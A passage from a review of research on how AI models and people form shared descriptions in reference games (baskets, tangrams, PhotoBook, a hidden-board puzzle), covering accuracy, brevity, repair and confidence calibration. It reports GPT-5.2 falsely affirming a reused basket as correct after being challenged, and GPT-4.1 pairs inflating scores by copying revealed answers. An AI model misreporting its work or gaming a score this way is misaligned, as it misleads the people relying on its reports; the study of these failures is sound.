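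The most damaging errors came when GPT-5.2 was the director. After round 1, it sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, or described a different basket from the one in the position it named. Even a matcher who understood every word would then put the wrong basket in that position and lose the point.

In round 1, one matcher told the director, GPT-5.2, that two baskets fit its description. GPT-5.2 said to choose the darker one, with the narrower band under the rim, and the matcher got it right. In round 2, GPT-5.2 described the band as "thin" from the start but no longer mentioned that the basket was the darker of the two. The matcher asked four questions about the band and the body before placing the basket correctly again. In round 3, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head, and the matcher, with no reason for doubt, wrote "done". In round 4, it described a basket that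 the matcher had already used. When the matcher pointed this out, GPT-5.2 replied "Got it" and said that this basket was correct for the new position too.

A human pair had trouble with the same two baskets and turned that difficulty into a name for one of them, "the one we worked hard on last time". The AI-human pair had just as much difficulty but got nothing from it.

Errors like the cat's head may also explain some of the drop in overlap for AI-human pairs, because a description of the wrong basket will share few words with the last round's description of the right one. If so, low overlap and low accuracy partly reflect the same mistakes, and only the rest of the drop shows that the director kept changing its words for the same basket.

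Conversely, the steady overlap in AI-AI pairs does not necessarily mean that the models remember earlier descriptions. A model that describes the same picture twice will repeat many words even if it remembers nothing of the first description. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) describes a way to separate the two explanations by building artificial pairs that keep the structure of the task but have no shared history. Zeng and colleagues did not make this comparison, so we cannot tell from their overlap figure whether the models were remembering earlier descriptions or producing similar ones afresh.

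### How people rated their partners, and when they stopped asking

After the last round, participants rated their partners from 1 to 5. They also rated how human their partners seemed, from 0 (definitely an AI) to 100 (definitely a person).

| Average rating | People directing a person | People matching for a person | People directing the AI | People matching for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.69 | 4.81 | 2.59 | 2.76 |
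| Helpfulness | 4.25 | 4.88 | 2.86 | 2.59 |
| Understanding | 4.53 | 4.63 | 2.55 | 3.18 |
| Adaptability | 4.63 | 4.69 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Improvement in the collaboration | 4.47 | 4.88 | 2.77 | 2.12 |
| Human-likeness (0–100) | 73.5 | 81.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 |

People who matched pictures for the AI gave their lowest rating to whether the collaboration had improved, and their pairs' accuracy fell fastest. They knew it was falling because they saw a score after every round. The ratings may also reflect people's opinions of AI in general, since most had clearly recognized that they were talking to one. Familiarity with AI does not explain the gap in ratings, as it did not differ significantly between the groups.

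Zeng and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized GPT-5.2 partly because it failed to build common ground. If so, this contributed to its failing the Turing test. But there are simpler clues, such as too much detail, since few people who have just put a basket in slot 9 would reply with a full description of its handles.

Some human matchers asked their AI director questions at first but later stopped. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these matchers realized the director communicated poorly and gave up. This fits the rule for when to ask, since a matcher does better to guess and finish the job after a few long answers that don't resolve the question.

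If people stop asking, an assistant loses the evidence that it has been misunderstood, and its conversations look smoother even though they are getting worse. AI-human pairs took about as many turns as human pairs, so turn counts alone would suggest a healthy amount of discussion. But the observation that people gave up comes from reading transcripts, and the researchers have not yet counted attempts to repair misunderstandings, so it isn't clear how common this was.

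### Simpler prompts, more reasoning and other models

Zeng and colleagues changed one thing at a time to see whether the AI-AI results depended on the setup, and ran each new version at most twice. Each round has 12 baskets, so one mistake in a single run moves the score by 8.3 percentage points. The table shows accuracy in percent, and each mixed pairing appears twice because the models also swapped roles.

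| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 18 pairs | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Simpler prompt | 100 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Low reasoning | 100 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| High reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
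| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

The simpler prompt left out the advice on conversation and the instruction to reason before each message. Accuracy still fell, so that advice did not cause the decline. The advice apparently caused some of the extra talk, because pairs with the simpler prompt used fewer words in every round and took 24 to 26 turns, close to the minimum.

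In the runs with more reasoning, accuracy never went below 91.7% at the low and medium levels. In round 4, the three reasoning levels averaged about 94%, compared with 77% in the main experiment. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground here, because accuracy did not rise steadily from round to round. That test is too strict, because a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right can gain at most one more. A better test is whether the pair keeps getting them right, and these pairs mostly did.

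The follow-ups mostly support the researchers on effort. Pairs with low reasoning went from 1,232 words to 1,134, and pairs with medium reasoning used more words at the end than at the beginning. The high-reasoning results are harder to classify. The content words in the descriptions fell by half, from 663 in round 1 to 327 in round 4, and every basket was right in the last round. However, the whole dialogue still ran to about 1,800 words, and one or two runs can't establish a trend. It would have been worth running this version 18 times, because the researchers were looking for shorter descriptions with no loss of accuracy.

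Pairing GPT-5.2 with a different model lowered accuracy. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy was already 25% and 33% in round 1, when there was no history to remember or misuse. This suggests a simpler problem than different models having more trouble sharing a perspective than two copies of one model. The researchers developed their prompts for GPT-5.2 and acknowledge that such detailed instructions may not carry over to other settings. Claude may have misread the instructions or the picture grid, or the two models may have described baskets in incompatible ways. Accuracy scores alone are not enough to determine which happened.

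### Why did accuracy fall?

AI-AI pairs scored about 92% in round 1, but their score fell by 16 points over the later rounds. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground", but that alone would not explain the decline. A model that treated every round as its first would keep scoring about 92%, without improving or getting quicker. Something in the later rounds must have made the pairs perform worse.

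The most likely cause is the way the model received its history. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* that the original setup did not show the pictures from earlier rounds again and put the current picture before all the old conversations. By round 4, the text contained four different baskets called "basket 3", and the model had a picture of only one. A director that mixed them up would describe baskets in the wrong order, which is the error the researchers noticed from round 2 on.

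The prompt made things worse by contradicting itself about whether the baskets changed between rounds. According to one line, feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets". Another line described a new round with the baskets in a different order, which suggests they were the same baskets. People could recognize a basket they had spent five minutes on, so they didn't need to be told. A model that followed the first line would have good reason to describe every basket from scratch and no reason to look for an agreed name.

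Earlier pictures matter because a phrase like "scary rodent" is nearly useless for finding a basket in a new grid if the reader never saw which basket it named. Tan and colleagues gave their models the correct answer with each earlier message, but GPT-5.2 had to work out again, from the wording alone, which basket each phrase had named. When Zeng, Paige and colleagues supplied the earlier pictures and told the models that the baskets recurred, pairs of AI models were highly accurate, but they remained wordy unless firmly told to be brief.

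So the falling accuracy is weak evidence about common ground, and the wordiness is better evidence. GPT-5.2 had been asked to be concise, and its partner's replies showed that its descriptions were working, so a person in its position would have tried saying less.

It is unclear why accuracy fell about three times as fast with a human matcher as with an AI one, when the same model was directing with the same prompt. The AI matcher's tiresome confirmations may have been useful. When it repeats that it has put the boxy picnic basket in position 3, the director gets a record of the pair's progress and a chance to spot a mistake, which it doesn't get from a human who writes "done". If so, GPT-5.2 depended on feedback that people regard as unnecessary, and its human partners had no way of knowing this. Another possibility is that human matchers lost patience and stopped checking. The corpus is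 public, so somebody could test the first explanation by comparing human matchers who wrote full replies with those who didn't.

Human-AI pairs also provide some evidence against the strong conclusion. The people directing cut their descriptions by about 32 content words a round, almost as fast as people directing other people. If GPT-5.2 had been unable to use anything from earlier rounds, its accuracy should have fallen as the descriptions shrank, but the change of −1.1 points a round was not significant. The people may have been learning which words worked on the model, much as the *Overcooked* players learned to keep out of their partner's way, so this doesn't prove that the model was learning. The low overlap in these pairs would fit with directors who were still trying out words. We would need the transcripts to tell which partner made the shorter descriptions work.

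These results come from one model at its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when the paper was published in July 2026. The low setting was reasonable for a study of live conversation, where waiting a minute for every reply would be annoying. But the researchers varied reasoning only between AIs, so it is unclear whether a model that takes longer would also be a better partner for a person. The replication with the earlier pictures had no human participants either. The steepest decline in the study occurred when an AI director was paired with a person, so that result most needs repeating with a sound memory of the earlier rounds.

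## Whether models shorten and reuse agreed descriptions

Once two people have settled on "scary rodent", they can use those two words for the rest of the session. The matcher has to work out which basket the short phrase refers to, and the director has to notice that the longer description is no longer necessary. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested these two skills separately and found that the vision-language models of the time could follow shortened descriptions but did not produce them.

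### Following short descriptions and producing them

The test used 54 recorded games in which one person described four similar photographs to another, six times each. Hua and Artzi tested models as listeners by giving them the human speaker's messages, which got shorter over the game. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 100% accuracy when the photographs appeared once, at the start, and kept their labels. Human listeners reached 99.5%. When GPT-4 had to interpret each message without the earlier ones, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last. The later messages were harder to understand alone, but seeing the earlier ones more than compensated for this.

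When labels stay fixed, a model can match a new message to an old one and copy the answer, as it could with the tangram transcripts that Tan and colleagues used. When the photographs changed places on every trial, GPT-4's score rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%.

As speakers, the models behaved quite differently from people. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote longer messages as the game went on, and GPT-4 and Claude introduced new words at a steady rate. Two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated their first message. To check how strong this tendency was, Hua and Artzi made a second version of each human transcript in which the speaker never shortened anything. Both open models assigned a higher probability to the altered version than to the original in all 54 cases.

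More detailed instructions helped the three larger models. A reminder of Grice's maxim of quantity, with a hint that the partner's needs might change, led GPT-4 and Claude to write less. Telling the models to shorten their messages on every trial worked for Gemini too. But the models also changed their wording as they shortened their messages. A listener who has learned "the red kite" gets little help from the equally short "beach toy". The models kept their wording stable only when the instructions spelled out the human strategy, which is to take the important words from the last message and stop changing the message once it can't get any shorter. Such a prompt would be useless for most tasks other than this game.

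The models are now of historical interest, but the study shows why later experiments need to measure both description length and word reuse. A pair that has formed a conceptual pact uses fewer words and keeps using the same ones.

### Fifty turns with the same partner

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested GPT-5 in October 2025 at its low reasoning setting. Each pair described each of ten tangrams five times, swapping roles after every turn. The matcher picked a figure without replying, and then both partners saw the target and the matcher's choice. The 109 human participants were students, and GPT-5 received the same instructions with some additions about format.

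| Pair type | Accuracy, first to last block of ten | Words per description | Word overlap with the previous block | Descriptions using a likeness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 68% |
| AI-AI | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout | 5% |
| Mixed | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 | 24% |

The AI-AI pairs learned faster than the people, reaching a success rate of 86% by the second block and 99% by the fourth. GPT-5 evidently used something from the earlier turns, because the same kind of description worked about half the time at first and almost every time later. Despite this success, its descriptions were only two words shorter after four blocks.

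Part of the difference comes from how GPT-5 described the figures. People mostly used a likeness, such as "the ice skater", while nearly all of GPT-5's messages to its copies listed shapes and angles, with or without a likeness. The human pairs in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study moved from describing parts to using likenesses over six trials, but GPT-5 never did. A list of parts is hard to shorten without losing something the matcher needs.

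The overlap figures need some care, because this measure differs from the one in the basket experiment. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two descriptions of the same figure, Jones and colleagues calculated

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a director shortens "leaping dancer with diamond head" to "leaping dancer". The basket measure would give 1, because both remaining words come from the earlier description. This measure gives 2/5, because the three dropped words lower the score. It therefore understates how much people reused their words and makes GPT-5, which hardly dropped any, look better by comparison.

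Mixed pairs improved but ended about 23 points behind human pairs. Their average of 30 words combines turns by people and turns by GPT-5, so it describes neither well. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. In an exploratory analysis, Jones and colleagues looked at whether directors stayed closer to the last description of a figure if it had worked than if it had failed. People did so with either kind of partner, and GPT-5 did so with copies of itself. With a human matcher, GPT-5 showed no detectable difference (p = 0.307). Since the partners took turns directing, the person had often written the last description, in a style that GPT-5 rarely used, which may be why GPT-5 didn't build on it.

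### Copying the human style

If mixed pairs fail because GPT-5's descriptions are long-winded and geometric, a different style should help. Jones and colleagues wrote a second prompt with instructions to use likenesses, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. They adjusted the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the messages looked like people's. They then compared 39 mixed pairs using this prompt with 39 using the old one and 32 human pairs.

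GPT-5 followed the instructions well. Messages in its games with people were now as short as those in human games, and 53% of the descriptions used only a likeness. It also began to stay closer to descriptions that had worked. Accuracy rose only slightly (p = 0.04) and remained far below that of human pairs. Word overlap did not rise significantly and also stayed below the human level. The overlap measure is biased against shortening, but this cannot explain the gap because messages in the two kinds of pairs were now about equally long.

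With the same prompt, copies of GPT-5 were highly accurate and as brief as humans. The comparison with the mixed pairs is not entirely fair, because the researchers had developed the prompt in games between copies. Still, it shows that brevity did not prevent the mixed pairs from understanding each other.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can agree on names for them. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 often could not find the figure a person had in mind. Wang and Rambow found that a later model, GPT-5.5, scored 58 points below human matchers on tangram descriptions. The two explanations overlap, because a model that can't see a skater in a silhouette won't understand "the ice skater" or produce that description itself. Better vision would help a model find the right figure, but two partners who both see well could still see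 the figures in incompatible ways.

The new style also made GPT-5 harder to recognize as an AI. Its partners believed it was human 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the original version and 84% for actual people. The manner of such an assistant may give the person working with it no sign of a misunderstanding.

### Why two experiments seemed to disagree

In the basket experiment, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies became less accurate from round to round, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that the model could not build common ground. A few months earlier, pairs of GPT-5 copies had become nearly perfect at tangrams. Zhao and Conwell (2025) report a worse result than either in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*. Five models played with copies of themselves, and accuracy stayed between 10% and 30% over six rounds. Bingham lists GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4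 among the models. They had the full conversation history, and the directors' first descriptions seemed mostly accurate, so the matchers may have performed worse than the directors.

The basket and tangram experiments differed in the objects, the model, the reasoning setting, the roles, the feedback, the memory of earlier pictures and the prompt. Zeng, Paige and colleagues, a group drawn from both teams, therefore ran a third experiment, the one with the corrected picture history. It had 40 sessions, each between copies of the same model, with ten for each combination of two models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5) and two prompts. Every session used the 12 baskets, fixed roles and five rounds, and the model received the earlier pictures in order along with what the partners had said about them.

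The researchers' implicit prompt reused the general advice from the basket experiment to be "concise but informative" and left the model to work out what this meant in practice. Their explicit prompt followed the humanlike prompt for tangrams, telling the model to keep descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use one or two words in later rounds. It also stated that the partner had to wait half a second for every character. At that rate, GPT-5.5's label "rect picnic" takes 5.5 seconds, while a 200-character description takes 100 seconds.

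| Model | Words per round, implicit prompt | Words per round, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | about 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | about 173 |

Accuracy was high in all four groups. With the implicit prompt, both models shortened their dialogues only modestly over the five rounds. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 used 59 words to describe all 12 baskets in round 1 and 33 in round 5. By then it was adding no new words, and 97.5% of the baskets were placed correctly. GPT-5.2 also became brief, but its final accuracy was 92.5%, which suggests that it sometimes cut too much. In the less successful sessions, pairs sometimes kept using a label like "dark round basket" that fitted more than one basket.

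GPT-5.5 was already using about five words per basket in round 1, before the partners had any shared history. A human director usually starts with a longer description and learns from the matcher how much of it is necessary. GPT-5.5 started short and got shorter because the prompt required both, so this may not be a conceptual pact, although the figures look much like one. Short descriptions were safe because its partner was a copy of itself, which was likely to see the basket in the same way.

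The decline in accuracy did not recur in the replication. The researchers had changed several things about the model's memory at once, so it isn't clear which change mattered most, but GPT-5.2 can evidently match the same baskets five times without getting worse. Descriptions were still wordy with both baskets and tangrams, with and without the earlier pictures, and in three versions of GPT-5. GPT-5.5 used 43% fewer words than GPT-5.2 under the same implicit prompt, so newer models may be getting briefer anyway, but it still used more words than human pairs had used in their first round.

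The replication did not retest pairs in which GPT-5.2 directed a person, where accuracy had fallen steeply, but the tangram experiment offers some indirect evidence. Jones and colleagues had kept the earlier pictures in GPT-5's context from the start, and their mixed pairs became more accurate, though they still did far worse than human pairs. The faulty memory may therefore have caused the steep fall, but keeping the earlier pictures in context does not seem to be enough to close the gap between mixed and human pairs.

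The replication also doesn't isolate the effect of asking for brevity, as Zeng, Paige and colleagues acknowledge. Their two prompts differed in output format, required reasoning and rules for interaction. With the implicit prompt, the director still had to fill in the form from the basket experiment before each message, then emphasize the features it had listed as distinctive. A model that has just written such a list will probably put most of it in the message, even in round 5. The researchers say a further test should change only the instruction to shorten.

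Reuse was not entirely spontaneous under either prompt, because the director received an instruction beside each new picture to "carry forward useful names and corrections". Models with the implicit prompt reused many of their words but dropped very few of the others.

### Partners who never met

Partners use some of the same words because they are describing the same object, so shared words alone don't show that they have agreed on a description. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Po-Ya Angela Wang, Chinmaya Mishra and colleagues tested for agreement using the artificial pairs mentioned earlier, whose members had never communicated.

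The human conversations came from 42 pairs who had played a spoken game with a board of 20 colored tangram pieces. One partner described a highlighted piece, the other guessed which it was, and they swapped roles after each correct guess. The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a typed version, with reasoning set to high and access to all earlier messages and pictures. The people eventually succeeded in 99.8% of rounds and GPT-5 in 95.0%.

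The researchers made each artificial pair by matching rounds from one real pair with rounds from another. Matched rounds had to involve the same shape at about the same point in the game and, where possible, have a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Both speakers thus had practice at describing the shape, but not with each other. If shared wording comes from the partners' own history, it should be less common in the artificial pairs.

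The main measure was how often a turn contained an expression that both partners had used, counting near-equivalents such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same expression. Among people, about one turn in five in the real pairs contained a shared expression. The odds were 6.85 times as high as in the artificial pairs, which implies roughly one turn in 28 in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, the odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.61, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

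People also shortened their descriptions much more than GPT-5 did. The second time a piece was the target, people used 15 words on average instead of 29, a reduction of 47%, while GPT-5 used 69 instead of 72, a reduction of 4%. GPT-5 had fewer chances to develop short names because the researchers ended a game whenever a model mentioned one of the labels it was supposed to keep secret. Each piece that came up in its games was the target only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 in the human games. But the difference from people was already clear the second time a piece was the target.

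The finding about shared wording is less certain. GPT-5 averaged 59 words per turn, and about 98% of its turns contained a shared expression in both the real and the artificial pairs. That is so close to the maximum that a difference would be hard to see. If two copies had agreed to call a piece "the crown" and then buried the phrase in a long description, the turn would have counted as shared anyway because of its other words. A second measure, which tracked how much shared wording the partners produced over time, put real GPT-5 pairs somewhat above artificial ones in the middle rounds. The partners' history may therefore have had some effect that the main measure could not detect.

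The artificial pairs also differed between the two groups. All GPT-5 pairs saw boards from a single human game, so two strangers could be looking at the same lime-green piece. Each human pair had its own boards, and matched pieces needed only the same outline, so they might differ in color or size. This would reduce the overlap between human strangers and make the human ratio larger.

It is also odd to call two copies of GPT-5 strangers, because they are likely to see a shape in the same way and choose the same words before either has proposed anything. Agreeing on a description therefore adds less. The control shows that GPT-5 did not need a shared history to match its partner's wording. Pairing it with a person or a different model would be a stronger test of whether it can use that history.

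The control still removes a frequent argument for common ground in AI-AI pairs. The steady overlap among the basket pairs and the high overlap among the tangram pairs don't show that they had agreed on names, because unrelated copies might have overlapped just as much. The rise from 56% to 99% in the tangram experiment is better evidence that GPT-5 used its history. But the feedback in that experiment showed which figure each description belonged to, so a matcher could have improved by looking up a familiar description while the director wrote what it would have written for anyone.

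### Good scores from copied answers

Accuracy can also overstate how well two copies of a model understand each other. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on PhotoBook, a game in which each player has a set of photographs and must work out which ones the partner also has. Each model played 50 three-round games against a copy of itself.

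| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

Human players exchanged many short messages, while the models sent a few long ones. GPT-4.1 scored within two points of the human players, but some of its score came from copying. A player would reveal its answers, for example that its first photograph was shared and the other two were not, and its partner would give the same ones. Copying works only when both players need the same pattern of answers, as they did in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher out of 6 on those rounds than on the others, compared with a difference of less than 0.1 for people.

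The models did adapt somewhat. All three used fewer words in round 3 than in round 1, although GPT-4o-mini and Claude used more in round 2. They also introduced fewer new words as the game went on, but the decline was steepest among people. These results are not as poor as those of the 2024 study, where the strongest models wrote more each time unless they had special instructions.

Imai and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 a revised prompt that told it not to reveal answers early and said that shorter dialogues with fewer turns would score higher. The advantage from matching answers fell to 0.26 points, and GPT-4.1 cut its words and turns more steadily over the rounds, though still less than people did. Models may be wordy only because they gain nothing from being brief, but the prompt changed several things at once, so this result doesn't isolate the cause.

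### When words cost nothing

Typing takes a person time and effort, while a model has no comparable reason to save words. Hua and Artzi, Jones and colleagues, and Imai and colleagues all offer this as an explanation for models' long messages. If they are right, a model might correctly predict what its partner would understand from two words and still send fifty.

In the Rational Speech Acts calculation, a description's value is the logarithm of its chance of success minus a penalty for each word. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per word and a 20-word description of a basket works 99% of the time, while "scary rodent" works 30% of the time in round 1 and 98% in round 4.

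| | 20-word description | "Scary rodent" |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −0.21 | −1.22 |
| Round 4 | −0.21 | −0.04 |

The speaker should choose the description with the higher value, which is the long one in round 1 and the short one in round 4. Without the penalty, the long description would still be slightly better in round 4, at −0.01 against −0.02 for the short one. The penalty also made the speaker in the simulations by Hawkins and colleagues drop her second word. A rational speaker with no penalty on length therefore has no reason to shorten her descriptions, however well she keeps track of what her partner knows. If a model's messages don't get shorter, that alone is weak evidence that the model cannot represent common ground.

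The other results are harder to explain by a lack of motive to be brief. When Jones and colleagues got GPT-5 to write messages of human length, it still did much worse with people than people did with each other, and a lack of motive to be brief can't account for the misunderstandings that remained. Wang, Mishra and colleagues make a related point in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. Having no reason to be brief might explain why GPT-5's descriptions stay long, but a speaker with no such reason could still include the names that she and her partner had agreed on. The researchers did not detect GPT-5 doing this, though their measure was poorly suited to detecting it.

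Models could also have learned to shorten repeated references by imitation, without any pressure to save effort, since people do this often and models are trained on large amounts of human text. For this reason, Hua and Artzi were surprised that models did not.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) tested whether models shorten their messages when the prompt supplies the missing cost. The study used a game without pictures, in which the speaker had to describe everyday things such as a dustpan without naming them. The prompt stated that every token (the unit of text a model produces) had a cost and that a shorter message was better if it was sufficient. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly shortened their messages at all. When the prompt also included a hint that the listener might need less information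 in later rounds, most models shortened their messages, but their wording was much less consistent than people's.

Telling those models about the downside of long descriptions was therefore not enough for them to infer that they should be brief. GPT-5.5 did become very brief when its prompt mentioned a waiting partner, but it was also told to use one or two words, and that instruction alone may explain the change. A prompt that mentioned only the waiting time would show whether newer models can infer the need for brevity themselves.

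The human speakers in the game without pictures shortened their messages even though their bonus depended only on the listener choosing correctly. This doesn't refute the argument that people shorten messages to save effort, since the speakers still had to type them. Hua and colleagues excluded the 35.5% of speakers whose wording changed the most, because these speakers had apparently taken the repeated rounds as a request for new descriptions. The human results therefore come from people who mostly reused their wording.

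The argument also leaves out the listener's share of the collaborative effort, since a person has to work to read what a model writes easily. A long message may do little harm when both partners are models. But in the basket experiment, pairs with an AI director and a human matcher used twice as many words as human pairs, which gave the matcher more to read. An assistant that takes its partner's effort into account has a reason to shorten its messages even if writing them takes it no effort.

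Ordinary training for success doesn't encourage shorter messages. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that when they rewarded a model only for being understood, its messages grew by 7% over a game. Adding a preference for shorter messages cut their length by up to 41%, and the people reading them found the right picture faster.

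## Noticing doubt, asking questions and repairing mistakes

Short descriptions save effort only if the listener notices when one of them fits several objects. Otherwise, the speaker has to discover the mistake herself.

Correcting a misunderstanding within the conversation is called repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) divides a repair into the source of the trouble, an initiation that signals the problem, and a completion that solves it. Either partner can start one. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, cite a finding from several languages that people start a repair about every 84 seconds on average.

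People don't always ask before they act, though. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which an architect told a builder what to make in Minecraft. Builders asked fewer than two clarification questions per conversation, typically about missing details ("what color blocks?"). They hardly ever asked about an ambiguous phrase. When one architect mentioned "the previous one", which could have meant two things, the builder guessed wrong, was told so, then tried again and asked "like that?"

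Acting first works in Minecraft because the architect can see the blocks and the builder can easily remove a wrong one. A listener who seldom asks can therefore still be a good partner, as long as the speaker can see what the listener has done. People behave differently when they have only one chance to reply. In *RAcQUEt* (2024), people answered questions that could refer to several things in a photograph, and 91% of their responses acknowledged the ambiguity, compared with 43.3% of GPT-4o's.

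### A puzzle with a hidden board

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the speaker can't see the pieces the listener has to choose from. In the puzzle, a Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker by text chat how to build it. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, such as a pink clockwise spiral and a pink counterclockwise one. The Worker can't see the target, and the Helper can't see the set of pieces. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more, which used the same target pieces in different arrangements.

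Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Half of them were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message.

Pairs with this shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly. In earlier research on human pairs, people who lost sight of each other's work compensated by giving more detailed descriptions and asking for clarification more often. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words with or without the shared view. When a person was the Helper and the pair had no shared view, GPT-4.1 asked clarification questions less often, and the person made repairs less often too. This is probably because a Helper who can't see the board finds out about a mistake only from what the Worker writes, and GPT-4.1 mostly wrote that it had placed the piece.

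GPT-4.1 did not always respond well when the person raised a doubt. As Helper, it told one Worker where to put a beige piece, and the Worker asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the Worker's progress and moved on to the next piece, when it could have asked what was on the board.

Corrections did not always last, either. One person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a cream piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, it placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the instruction. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting a repair, but the new pattern might have needed a different orientation, so the example doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 had lost track of the correction. Overall, the pairs got no better at completing puzzles from the first to the last.

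With a shared view, human Workers asked fewer questions in later puzzles. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because GPT-4.1 did not build on their questions, though they may also have understood more. Some human matchers in the basket experiment also seemed to give up asking. When both partners in that experiment were AIs, Zeng and colleagues found that the matcher sometimes chose the wrong basket even after the director had answered its question properly.

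Some human Helpers unexpectedly began to refer to pieces by identification numbers they could not see, with instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". GPT-4.1, as Worker, had to give a piece's number to move it, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. The Helpers' use of the numbers resembles a conceptual pact, except that only the person changed how they referred to the pieces. GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions alongside the numbers, so the person had just as much to read and also had to remember which number belonged to which piece. Some people asked GPT-4.1 for a list of the numbers.

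The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view, and Poelitz and colleagues stress that the findings are specific to GPT-4.1. The study also did not pair people with each other, so the human comparison comes from older experiments with different materials.

### Did the model have any doubt?

The same three researchers returned to these conversations later in 2026 to find out why so few mistakes were discovered. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separates four abilities. The Worker has to recognize that a description may fit several pieces and communicate its doubt. The Helper has to notice the doubt and act to resolve it.

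To test the first ability, the researchers identified by hand which piece each Helper had meant. GPT-4.1 chose the correct piece in 53% of 554 placements. The researchers then measured its confidence in two main ways. The first was the probability it gave to the piece's number as it wrote the instruction to place that piece. For the second, they showed it the same conversation in a separate request and asked for a probability for each of the 24 pieces. They never used these probabilities to choose the move.

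They also tried a standard correction for overconfidence, called temperature scaling. If $s_i$ is the model's score for piece $i$, the corrected probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

A larger temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. The best value here was 16.5, which flattens them a great deal.

| Source of the confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
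|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities after scaling | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Separately elicited beliefs | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was far lower for the elicited beliefs. A robot that used the token probabilities and asked only when it was less than 80% sure would almost never ask, although nearly half its choices were wrong.

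AUROC is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct placement than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three measures did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. The elicited beliefs gave a much better estimate of how often GPT-4.1 was wrong, but they were not clearly better at identifying which placements were wrong. Scaling the token probabilities gave almost the same calibration as the elicited beliefs.

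Elicited beliefs do have a practical advantage, because the researchers could also get them from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities were unavailable. But a stated probability may not reflect how uncertain the model was when it chose. According to *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), the confidence that vision-language models state changes little when researchers replace or remove parts of the reasoning that led to the answer. Which source is better also depends on the model and task. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), token probabilities from small open models detected errors on degraded images with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the confidence those models stated was no better than chance.

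### Vague words and similar pieces

Poelitz and colleagues next tested whether the elicited beliefs changed when the task became more ambiguous. They measured the spread of a belief by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

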